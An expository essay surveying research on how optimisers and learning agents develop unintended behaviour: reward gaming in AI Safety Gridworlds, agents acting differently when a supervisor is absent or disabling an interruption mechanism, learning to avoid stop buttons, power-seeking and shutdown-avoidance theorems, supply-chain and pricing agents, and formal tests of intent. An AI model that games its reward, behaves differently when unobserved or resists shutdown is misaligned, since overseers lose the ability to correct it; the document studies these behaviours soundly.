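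Not every optimiser would learn to inflate the baseline. A model predictive controller treats the baseline as a fixed number unless its model includes the rule for calculating it, and its horizon would also have to cover at least the five baseline days and three event days. A reinforcement learning program doesn't need the rule. It can try heavy afternoon use by chance during training and keep doing it because more reward follows, provided that the simulator calculates payments as the real scheme does and that training gives enough weight to rewards several days later. Regulators have taken companies to court for inflating baselines, but whether such a program intends to do so is a separate question.

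*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues of how a proxy can go wrong. It can measure the right things but weigh them wrongly, as when an objective penalises late orders too lightly. It can represent the same concept with a different property, as the baseline does with past consumption in place of what a factory would have consumed. Or it can measure the right property in too few places, as with the air sensor near the cold store's door.

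Experiments show that ordinary learning programs readily exploit such gaps. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid worlds in which the program's reward differed from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Two standard programs, A2C and Rainbow, earned high rewards while doing badly on the hidden score. In one world, the programs were supposed to water tomatoes but learned to alter their own observations instead.

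Another of these worlds had a forbidden shortcut, and a program that took it lost 30 points only if a supervisor was present. Both programs learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The supervisor's presence was just an input that predicted a penalty, though the resulting behaviour looks like sneaking. Leike and colleagues compare it with the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, although in that case people had written the software to recognise the test. A log of the system's behaviour can look the same whether an engineer wrote such a rule or a program learned it.

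These are toy environments, and there is less evidence from working plants. The closest example Luo and colleagues report is the 47°F setting, which satisfied a limit because of a quirk in the sensors.

### Why some learners avoid interruption

In the invented warehouse described earlier, robots stopped visiting a station after the worker there repeatedly pressed the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) analyse a similar case in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers still want it to go out, but the interruptions have changed the task it learns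 from.

Whether a robot learns this depends partly on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, both move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the next action and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, even if the system then takes a different one, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the system takes next.

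Suppose serving the busy station is worth 10 points and serving another station is worth 7. The worker at the busy station stops the robot on half of its visits, and a stopped robot earns nothing. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values a trip to the busy station at 10, because serving it is still the best action there. Sarsa values the trip at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because half the time the next action is standing still. So a robot that learns by Sarsa switches to the other station, while one that learns by Q-learning keeps going to the busy one. To make this switch, the Sarsa robot needs no representation of the worker, the button or being switched off, only a learned estimate that trips to the busy station earn fewer points on average.

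This difference appears only if the software treats the stop as an action the robot was forced to take. If it treats the stop as something that happens in the warehouse, like a blocked aisle, Q-learning also learns to stay away. Leike and colleagues ran into this problem in a grid world that represents a warehouse. The direct route to the goal passes through a corridor where the program has a 50% chance of being stopped, but a detour leads to a button that disables the stopping mechanism. A2C, which learns from its own actions as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored it, but only after a small code change made it learn from the move that took place, rather than the one it had proposed, when the mechanism overrode a move. In a real warehouse, an equally small detail of how the software logs a stop could decide whether the robots learn to avoid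 a station.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't keep it from learning what would be best without any further interruptions. A system can be easy to stop and still not meet this definition. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that anyone can make a policy interruptible by adding an override, but the override may change what the system learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa with a small change, updating from the action that the system's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

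The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and a system that keeps trying every action in every situation forever. The stop button must also fail some of the time, because otherwise the system might never explore what lies beyond the point where people stop it. In the proof, the button's reliability therefore approaches 100% only gradually. No warehouse could accept an emergency stop that sometimes does nothing, so the result is more useful as evidence about which learning rules carry a bias than as a guarantee for a particular site. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method has such a repair. They also set aside planned stops, such as nightly maintenance, for which a good system should prepare by finishing or handing over its work.

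This analysis does not apply to some systems, such as a frozen policy, which stays the same however often people stop it. A fleet planner can count stopped robots as slow trips and raise its travel-time estimate for the station involved. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce a bias of its own, so deleting the stopped trips from the records may not fix the estimate. For example, if workers press the stop button mostly when the aisles are crowded, deleting those trips makes the station look faster than it is.

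DeepMind's chiller controller learned from what happened after each action, so handovers to the old controller could in principle have affected its estimates. If the old rules used more energy, the actions just before a handover would have looked slightly worse than they were. Luo and colleagues report no such effect. With a 15-minute horizon, it could have affected only about the last three steps before a handover, and the engineers may have removed it when they prepared the data.

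### The theorem about keeping options open

Learning rules explain how a system could come to avoid interruption, but there is also a more general argument that avoiding it is often optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions keeps a range of options available. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve many different goals and measures it by the average value an optimal policy could obtain across many reward functions. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, a position with one possible outcome is worth ½ on average, while a position with a choice of two is worth ⅔, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers.

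A delivery robot at a junction illustrates what "most" means here. The left turn leads to one loading bay, the right turn leads to three, and the robot will stay for good at whichever bay it reaches. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the bays in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so turning right is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments. The general proof is similar. If an assignment makes left better, swapping the left bay's reward with that of a bay on the right makes right better, so left can never be better in more than half of the cases.

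In this theory, shutdown is a state that the system can never leave, like the single bay on the left. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under most reward functions for software that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues extrapolate that such software would generally stop people from switching it off if it physically could.

The theorem needs several conditions that industrial software may not meet:

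- It covers optimal policies in finite problems where the software observes everything relevant. Real controllers are rarely optimal and see only what their sensors report.
- The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, in the way that the three bays on the right include a match for the one on the left. Irregular randomness in the environment can break this match.
- Shutdown must be permanent. A stop button in a warehouse usually leads to a restart, after which the robot has all its options again.
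- "Most" gives every assignment of rewards equal weight, but engineers don't choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that it may be hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives of this kind.

The simulated cooling plant shows why the last condition matters. If the only objective is to minimise energy use, the optimal policy is to turn every chiller off, which is an exception to the general tendency. A reward for the number of orders delivered would favour staying on. An operator who knows the objective can work out whether it favours staying on, so a theorem about most objectives adds little.

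*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal policies to any decision-making method that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its parameters, including many imperfect ones. But the result is still about how many of the possible parameter settings lead to power-seeking, so it doesn't establish what a particular trained controller will do.

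Fourie argues more broadly from work like this that the ends people impose on advanced AI systems make certain means necessary, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. He therefore thinks people should manage these tendencies rather than expect to eliminate them. He also allows that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, users and infrastructure interact in an unplanned way. His argument may hold for very general systems with long horizons, but in a plant with one narrow objective, the means are often necessary only because of a particular price, payment rule or way of logging stops, which the operator may be able to change.

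## How several optimisers together produce patterns that none of them pursues

In a supply chain or a market, the output of one optimiser becomes the input of the next, and the group can behave in ways that no single objective rewards. A factory may receive wildly varying orders for a product that sells steadily, or two sellers may seem to punish each other for cutting prices. An engineer who examines any one of the optimisers may find only a sensible rule.

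### How order swings grow up a supply chain

In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more than the sales behind them, and the variation grows at each step up the supply chain. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name when they noticed that orders for nappies fluctuated widely although consumer demand was fairly constant. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traces the effect to four ordinary practices: updating forecasts from recent sales, ordering in batches, stocking up when prices are low, and ordering extra when supplies are short. Without them, each company would order exactly what it had just sold, so its orders would vary no more than its sales.

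Forecasting is enough to cause the effect by itself. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied how it depends on forecasts and delivery times, and they set out the mathematics in a companion chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. Suppose a shop forecasts demand each week by averaging its sales over the last p weeks. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L weeks of forecast demand, where L is the supplier's lead time. Its order is

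qₜ = (1 + L/p) · Dₜ₋₁ − (L/p) · Dₜ₋ₚ₋₁,

where D is weekly sales. The first term replaces last week's sales and adjusts the stock target for the new figure in the average. The second adjusts the target for the old figure that has dropped out. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of sales, which gives

Var(q) / Var(D) = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

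If the shop also holds a safety stock based on its forecast errors, its orders vary at least this much.

For example, take L = 2 and p = 5, and suppose a shop that normally sells 100 cartons a week sells 110 in one week. It orders 114: 110 to replace what it sold, and 4 more because the average has risen by 2 and the target covers two weeks. Five weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it orders 96. A wholesaler that follows the same rule responds to the order for 114 by ordering about 120, and the distributor above it orders about 127. The factory therefore receives an order 27% above normal, although customers bought only 10% more for a single week.

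With these numbers the variance grows by a factor of 2.12 at the first stage. If the wholesaler and the distributor follow the same rule, it grows by a factor of about 13.5 over all three stages. The chapter gives 2.12³, or about 9.5, as a lower bound. The actual growth is higher because a large order from the shop tends to come five weeks before a small one, and the rule amplifies that pattern. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five reduces the factor to 1.22 at the first stage and about 1.9 over all three, but the forecasts then respond more slowly to real changes. Sharing the shop's sales figures also reduces the growth. Chen and colleagues show that if every stage forecasts from those figures, the formula applies once, with the lead times added together. For three stages of two weeks each and five-week averages, L is 6 and the factor is about 6.3, less than half of 13.5 but still far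 above 1.

The calculation assumes that companies can return surplus goods at no cost, so orders can be negative. According to the chapter, simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference.

The distributor's software only applies a fixed formula to its own sales. It does not plan ahead or use any information about the other companies, but a factory manager who sees these orders might still suspect the distributor of hoarding before a shortage.

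### Why buyers order more than they need

The shortage case looks more like deliberate strategy. When a supplier cannot fill every order, it may give each buyer the same fraction of its order. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it orders will order 200.

In an invented example, ten buyers each need 100 units and the supplier has 500. If they all order 100, each receives 50. If one buyer orders 200 while the others order 100, it receives 91 and the others 45 each. If they all order 200, the supplier fills a quarter of each order instead of half, and each buyer receives 50 again, but a buyer who goes back to ordering 100 on its own receives only 26.

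Lee and colleagues prove that in a game of this kind a buyer's best order is larger than it would be if supplies were unlimited. The exaggeration is limited because buyers in their model don't know how much the supplier will have. If supplies are plentiful, a buyer receives everything it ordered and has to pay to store the surplus. Free returns and easy cancellation weaken this limit. Buyers may also exaggerate their orders because of an imagined shortage. The behaviour is much older than supply-chain software, and *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* quotes a description of it from 1924.

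A purchasing manager who orders 200 units may know that she needs only 100 and that the supplier will take her order as a sign of demand. A learned policy may output the same order only because larger orders after poor deliveries led to fewer lost sales in training. It needs the recent fill rate as an input, but it doesn't need to estimate what the supplier believes. In both cases, the supplier receives the same misleading figure and may build capacity for demand that doesn't exist.

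The manager and the policy would respond differently if the supplier changed its rule. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did among its dealers. A manager who hears about the new rule can stop exaggerating the same day, because the size of her order no longer affects her share. A frozen policy would keep ordering 200 whenever deliveries fell short, and one that was still learning would lower its orders only after some experience of the new rule.

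Allocation by past sales may also replace the incentive to inflate orders with an incentive to inflate sales. A dealer could cut prices now to earn a bigger share in the next shortage, much as a factory can inflate its electricity baseline. *Capacity choice and allocation*, a theoretical paper on the same problem, proves that many allocation rules encourage buyers to order more than they need, while others make it best for them to order exactly what they need. However, no rule of the second kind maximises the buyers' total profit, which may be one reason why suppliers keep using rules that encourage exaggerated orders.

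### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s that lets students experience the bullwhip effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player decides how much to order from the next one up. They cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive. Each week, a player pays 0.50 for each case in stock and 1 for each case owed. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

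Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents and ran the game 30 times for each setup. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams. In the best setup, the agents used a small Qwen model, had a spending limit and could see current customer demand. Their average cost over 20 weeks was 652, 80% lower than the students' 3,207. The paper identifies the model inconsistently, as Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the results table.

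The comparison also makes the agents look better than they should, because a few student teams did very badly and raised the average. The median of the 11 student results was 1,735, and the best was 696, almost as low as the best agents' average. GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142 without any of the extra measures, which was 33% below the student average but worse than the median team. The older GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093, more than twice the student average.

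Costs also varied widely between runs of the same game. Long and colleagues report that, in what they call earlier models, the standard deviation of total cost ranged from 13% of the mean for GPT-4o mini to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick, though elsewhere they count Llama 4 Maverick among the newer models. GPT-4o mini varied the least of these but had one of the highest total costs. In a longer, 25-week version of the game, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run.

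The paper introduces the term "agent bullwhip" for the growth of these differences. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week, whereas the researchers measured how much one player's order in a given week varied across repeated runs with identical demand. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance increases from one player or week to the next. With the Qwen model, the retailer ordered almost the same amounts in every run, while the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely. The differences remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused them.

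A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows how this can happen. Each player has a stock target, based on a forecast, and makes small random errors in setting it. The next player treats the resulting order as demand and amplifies the error. The variance passed on grows at each stage by at least the factor

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ),

where θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. Chen and colleagues derive a factor of the same form for ordinary demand swings when companies use this kind of forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 1.7. If all four players make errors of the same size, the variance of the factory's orders is then at least ten times that of the retailer's, even though demand never changes. Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow this formula, but it shows how little randomness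 each player needs to contribute.

### What made the agents more reliable

Long and colleagues tried taking the most common answer out of 10, and then out of 100, for every order. Neither reduced the variation between runs, as it should have if that variation came from chance in how a model picks its words. They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, and are not just varying by chance around a good one. In their mathematical model, any error left after the vote also grows as it moves up the chain, which is another reason voting did not help.

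A spending limit worked better. In the 20-week game, it lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for the Qwen model, which already did well. In the 25-week game, a limit of twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the mean to 12%. But the researchers knew the total demand when they set the limit. A company that underestimated demand could leave its agents unable to respond to a real increase in sales.

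Further training on the task gave the largest improvement. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that runs a group of simulated games and reinforces decisions that led to lower costs than the same player had in the other games. All four players shared one model during training, then played as separate copies of it using only local information. Qwen's average cost in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst result fell from 2,847 to 1,353.

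Training a separate model for each player on that player's own costs gave worse results than no training at all. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to information about costs across the whole chain. However, the successful version they report also scored each player's decisions on that player's own later costs. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from sharing one model, which learned from all four players' experience, and less from a shared objective.

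### Whether the agents panic

Long and colleagues describe the largest orders as "panic buying", which an agent does when it runs out of stock. They measured order sizes and costs, neither of which requires anything like fear. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the models overreact to backlogs or neglect goods they have already ordered. For example, a retailer might be 20 cases short when deliveries take three weeks. If it orders an extra 20 cases every week until the first delivery arrives, it will have ordered 60 cases to fill a gap of 20. This looks like panic to the wholesaler, but the retailer has only failed to subtract the goods on their way. The success of the spending limit doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a limit blocks large orders whatever causes them.

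*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler explanation with DeepSeek and GPT models in a similar game. It estimated how strongly each order depended on the agent's stock and on its goods on order. A player who accounts for both properly weights them equally, but the agents consistently gave too little weight to goods on order, as human players do.

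John Sterman, who ran experiments with the Beer Game in the 1980s, blamed the bullwhip effect on human players' misunderstanding of delayed feedback. Lee and colleagues replied that perfectly rational players would also produce it if they had to infer demand from the orders they received. In Jiang and colleagues' game, customer demand varied randomly but its distribution was known and never changed, so the language-model players had much less reason to revise their forecasts. The variance of orders still rose along the chain, by 74% to 82% depending on the models. Sterman's explanation therefore seems to fit language-model agents better, at least in this game.

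Policies trained by reinforcement learning amplified orders in the same game, although they could not express alarm in words. A fixed rule that tracked recent demand showed no statistically significant amplification. The mathematics of forecasting suggests that such a rule should amplify orders somewhat, so the test may have missed a small effect.

Jiang and colleagues also describe the agents as "self-interested". When they replaced one agent above the retailer with a more capable model, that agent's own costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. But the game scored each agent on its own costs, so "self-interested" describes the task they were given at least as much as the agents themselves. When the researchers let the agents see each other's stock and backlogs, the pattern disappeared, although each agent still had the same objective. This suggests that the agents had raised the chain's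 total costs mainly because they could not see the rest of the chain.

### How learned prices can resemble punishment

Programs that set prices can also affect each other without exchanging any messages. In an invented example, two haulage companies serve the same route, and each uses a program that chooses a high or a low price every morning. A company's daily profit depends on both prices:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
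|---|---|---|
| Company charges high | 10 | 2 |
| Company charges low | 12 | 6 |

On any single day, the low price earns more whatever the rival does. If the programs counted only that day's profit, both would charge the low price and earn 6.

Now suppose that both programs learn by Q-learning, can see yesterday's two prices, and have learned to charge the high price if those prices were the same and the low price if they were different. Both then charge the high price every day. If one cuts its price once, it earns 12 that day. The next day both charge the low price and earn 6, and on the third day both return to the high price. Someone who read the log would probably interpret this as a betrayal, a punishment and a reconciliation.

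The price cut gains 2 on the first day and loses 4 on the second, so it is unprofitable when the discount factor γ is above 0.5 (4γ > 2). With γ = 0.9, two days at the high price are worth 10 + 9 = 19, while cutting the price is worth 12 + 5.4 = 17.4. With γ = 0.3, keeping the high price is worth 13 and cutting it is worth 13.8, so a program that keeps learning will start to undercut its rival and the high prices will collapse. Customers may therefore pay more because an engineer chose a high discount factor for some other reason.

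The example shows that these two policies support each other once both programs have them, but it doesn't show that learning programs would often find them. Each program has to learn while its rival is also changing, and both could easily settle on the low price instead. More competitors, unpredictable demand or prices that rivals cannot see would probably make high prices harder to sustain.

In this example, the program that charges the low price after a rival's cut loses nothing, whereas a person punishing a rival might accept a loss to teach it a lesson. The rival will also charge the low price that day, so matching it earns 6, while the high price would earn 2. Matching also brings back the high prices a day sooner. The program's estimates don't include any benefit from discouraging future cuts. That effect appears only in the rival's estimates, where cutting the price now has a lower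 value than keeping it high.

An engineer could test for a purpose by replacing the rival with a program that always charges the low price, so that punishing it achieves nothing. If the original program's policy is frozen, it will alternate between the two prices forever, because charging the high price makes the programs' prices differ and charging the low price makes them match again. It will earn 4 a day on average, while always charging the low price would earn 6. If the original program is still learning, it will probably stop raising its price. Neither response suggests that it was trying to discipline its rival.

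Better evidence of intent would be a program that cuts its price at an immediate loss, but stops doing so when its rival's future prices are fixed. A planning program that predicts its rival's reactions could pass this test, because it could cut its price to influence the rival. Language-model agents could pass it too, and they can also discuss prices with each other. Customers pay the same high price in every case, though competition law may treat the cases differently.

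## What intent means and how it can be tested

If the warehouse robots neglect a station, the supervisor may want to know whether they are doing so to avoid the stop button. This is a question about intent, and answering it takes more than predicting where the robots will go. Researchers have no standard way to test software for intent. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, they have not even agreed on a formal definition of intention, and a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to formally define it "the road to hell".

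### Acting for a reason and committing to a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. A manager may intend to change suppliers next spring, place an order intentionally, or place it with the intention of getting through a strike. Questions about odd software behaviour mostly involve the third use, because they are about what the behaviour is for.

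The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe approached intention through the question "Why?". Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads her book as first of all an account of doing something on purpose. A plant operator who is asked why she is closing a valve might answer that she is raising the pressure. Asked why again, she might say that she is keeping the boiler running overnight. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that such answers reverse the order of the person's own reasoning, which here began with the boiler and ended with the valve.

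Thompson also describes a comparison between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket, whereas the detective changes his list. A controller's target works like the shopper's list, since the controller changes the plant when it doesn't match the target. But a thermostat also has a target of this kind, so having one is probably not enough for intention.

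Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, emphasised that intending something involves a commitment beyond wanting it most. A manager who has decided to change suppliers, for example, stops weighing up the question, arranges other things around the decision, and avoids plans that conflict with it. Some programmers have built this idea into software that keeps explicit records of its beliefs, desires and adopted plans. An engineer can look up what such a program "intends", but a trained neural network has no such record.

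### Aims, means and foreseen results

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts instead from the distinctions that courts already use. One of his examples is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The man has direct intent towards the payout, which is his end, and the destruction of the aircraft, which is his means, because he acts in order to bring both about. Oblique intent covers results that a person does not aim at but foresees as virtually certain, such as the passengers' deaths if the bomb explodes.

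A side effect is an outcome that an action causes but that was not part of the reason for acting. The passengers' deaths are therefore a side effect that the bomber obliquely intends. An agent that does not foresee a side effect does not intend it, even obliquely.

In everyday language, people use "intentionally" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he doesn't intend to harm them. Some disagreements about whether software acted "intentionally" may come from this difference between knowingly causing a result and acting in order to cause it.

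Ashton lists what a system needs before the question of intent makes sense. It must be able to choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, follow plans that depend on the situation, and prefer some outcomes to others. He also sets out twelve conditions for a good definition, and several of them decide difficult cases:

- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result, but the result need not be likely. An assassin who hits his target from very far away still intended to hit it.
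- What counts is the agent's own model of the world, even if the model is wrong.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the steps that are necessary to reach it.
- Intent doesn't depend on success, and one should judge it as of the moment of action.
- An agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it has a commitment to take them.

Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it and aimed at it. He accepts indirect evidence of an aim: the agent could have chosen an action less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this makes almost every avoidable and foreseeable side effect directly intended. For example, the bomber could have made the passengers' deaths less likely by leaving the bomb at home, so those deaths would count as directly intended. This blurs the line Ashton wants to draw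 between direct and oblique intent.

### The definition of Ward and colleagues

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a test for intent. In its informal version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if it would do just as well by choosing a different action, were that action certain to lead to the same outcome. For example, a woman waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intended to make them grow.

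In another of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

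The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π′ that it could have followed:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W].

U is the agent's total score, and Y is the set of outcomes that it may have intended. A setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control could turn out, and W is a set of these settings. The left side is the score the agent expects from its actual policy, π. On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the settings in W, the outcomes in Y are guaranteed to turn out as they would have under π. If the right side is at least as large as the left, then bringing about Y was the reason for preferring π. Both expectations use the agent's own model of the world.

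The set Y must contain only the outcomes needed to meet the condition, because it could otherwise include irrelevant ones. In an invented example, an ordering program buys an extra pallet for €10. The pallet prevents €50 of penalties for late orders, earns a €40 rebate and makes an aisle narrower, which doesn't affect the score. Buying it therefore nets €80. If only the penalties were avoided by other means, not buying would be worth €50. If only the rebate were guaranteed, not buying would be worth €40. Both amounts are less than €80, so neither outcome is enough alone. If both were guaranteed, not buying would be worth €90, which is more than €80. The program therefore intended both outcomes, and the narrower aisle is left out of Y because it makes no difference to the result.

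Adding the narrow aisle to the set would leave the €90 unchanged. Ward and colleagues rule out this addition by requiring Y to be minimal, which means that no smaller part of Y satisfies the condition. They apply the same requirement to the settings. If a program orders early in case a delivery is late, it doesn't intentionally prevent a shortage in the weeks when the delivery arrives on time, because there would have been no shortage anyway.

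### Whether the factory's program intended to raise the baseline

The factory that inflated its electricity baseline is a good test of the definition. With three event days, using extra power on the baseline days brings in €450 in extra payments and costs €300 in electricity, for a net gain of €150. Using the normal amount gains nothing. Suppose the program chose the extra use because its own model predicted these results.

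| Outcome guaranteed | Normal use would net | Compared with €150 from inflating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher baseline | €450 | Better | Intended |
| Strain on the grid | €0 | Worse | Side effect |
| Extra €300 electricity bill | −€300 | Worse | Side effect |

The program therefore intended to raise the baseline, but only as a means to an end. It didn't intend to strain the grid. Ashton would call the strain obliquely intended if the program's model predicted it as nearly certain, but a program that models only meter readings and payments doesn't predict it.

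Under this definition, an agent intends its instrumental goals. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot whose plan includes getting beans, operating the machine and resisting attempts to switch it off. The robot intends each step because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. Similarly, DeepMind's chiller controller made the condenser water colder only because this saved energy, and it could have run the cooling towers less if the water had already been cold.

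Under the definition, a program that optimises by way of an intermediate outcome intends that outcome, so saying that it "was only optimising" doesn't show that it lacked intent. Someone who says this may mean that the program wasn't conscious, or that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Both may be true, but the definition doesn't require consciousness or deceit.

### What the definition corrects in earlier work

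Ward and colleagues build on a two-stage definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The first stage finds the variables that an agent intends to affect, using a test much like the one above. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. The second stage identifies the intended value of that variable, which is the best one the agent considers possible. Here that value is survival, so the surgeon did not intend the death even if the patient dies.

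The earlier definition goes wrong when the agent can't influence the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends videos and scores points when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score whatever it recommends. The earlier definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, while their own implies that it intends this only when its recommendation made the difference. They prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, according to its own model, its decision causes that outcome.

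Another difficulty is that intent can depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who chooses between two jobs with the same pay, one of which will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative to the impressive job is having no job, he takes it both to earn money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. Ward and colleagues also compare a policy with a chosen set of alternatives, so an investigator has to say what else the software could have done.

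The choice of variables matters too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who studies for an exam. The effort lowers her utility by 1, but good grades are worth 10 to her and lead to a job worth another 10, so studying yields 19. If the job alone were guaranteed, not studying would yield 10, which is less than the 19 from studying. If the grades were guaranteed, not studying would yield 20, because the job follows from the grades. The grades are therefore a minimal set on their own, and the definition implies that she did not intend to get the job.

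This seems wrong, and Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it uses the same kind of minimality. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve it by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of the grades from their role in getting the job. Using too few variables can also cause the opposite problem. If a model of the factory used one variable for both high consumption and strain on the grid, the strain would count as intended.

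### Instrumental control incentives

A causal diagram can rule out some intentions before anyone runs a test. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from its decision to the outcome and on to its score. In the factory's diagram, extra consumption leads to strain on the grid, but no arrow leads from the strain to the payment, so the program cannot intend the strain. If the strain caused the grid operator to call more event days, the diagram would have such an arrow, and the program could intend the strain as well.

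Tom Everitt and other researchers had earlier used the same kind of path to identify what they call an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive if its score could change when its decision influences the outcome independently of the decision's other effects. The incentive depends on what an optimal policy could gain or lose through the outcome, whereas intention depends on why the system chose its actual policy. For example, a factory's learning program may have an incentive to raise the baseline but never discover how to do so.

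A suitable path in the diagram means that the agent could intend the outcome, but it does not establish that the agent does. For any diagram with such a path, the proof shows only that there are some numbers for which the agent intends the outcome. In the factory's case, the path from consumption to payment exists with either one event day or three, but with one day the trick loses money, so a good optimiser would not use it.

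### Inferring intent from behaviour

An investigator often can't inspect a system's model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition, which replaces the comparison of scores with an experiment. This experiment is the basis of an intervention test. The investigator guarantees the suspected outcome by other means and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of guarantees would have had the same effect, the system intended the outcome.

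*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition behavioural rather than mentalistic. This describes the experimental version well, but the original one depends on what the agent's own model predicts. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions:

1. The system is robustly optimal, which means that after every change in its environment it follows a policy with the highest possible expected score.
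2. It departs from the alternative policy only when this gives a strictly higher score, so it breaks ties in favour of the alternative.

Real systems often violate the first assumption. A fleet planner that switches between nearly equal plans may change its behaviour after an intervention for an unrelated reason, which would look like intent. A controller that adapts slowly may appear to lack intent because it keeps behaving the same way after the intervention, even if the outcome was its only reason for acting. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural version can ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it most appropriate for systems that behave most like rational agents.

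Ward and colleagues illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin directly in front of the character, the program still headed for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was nearby, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

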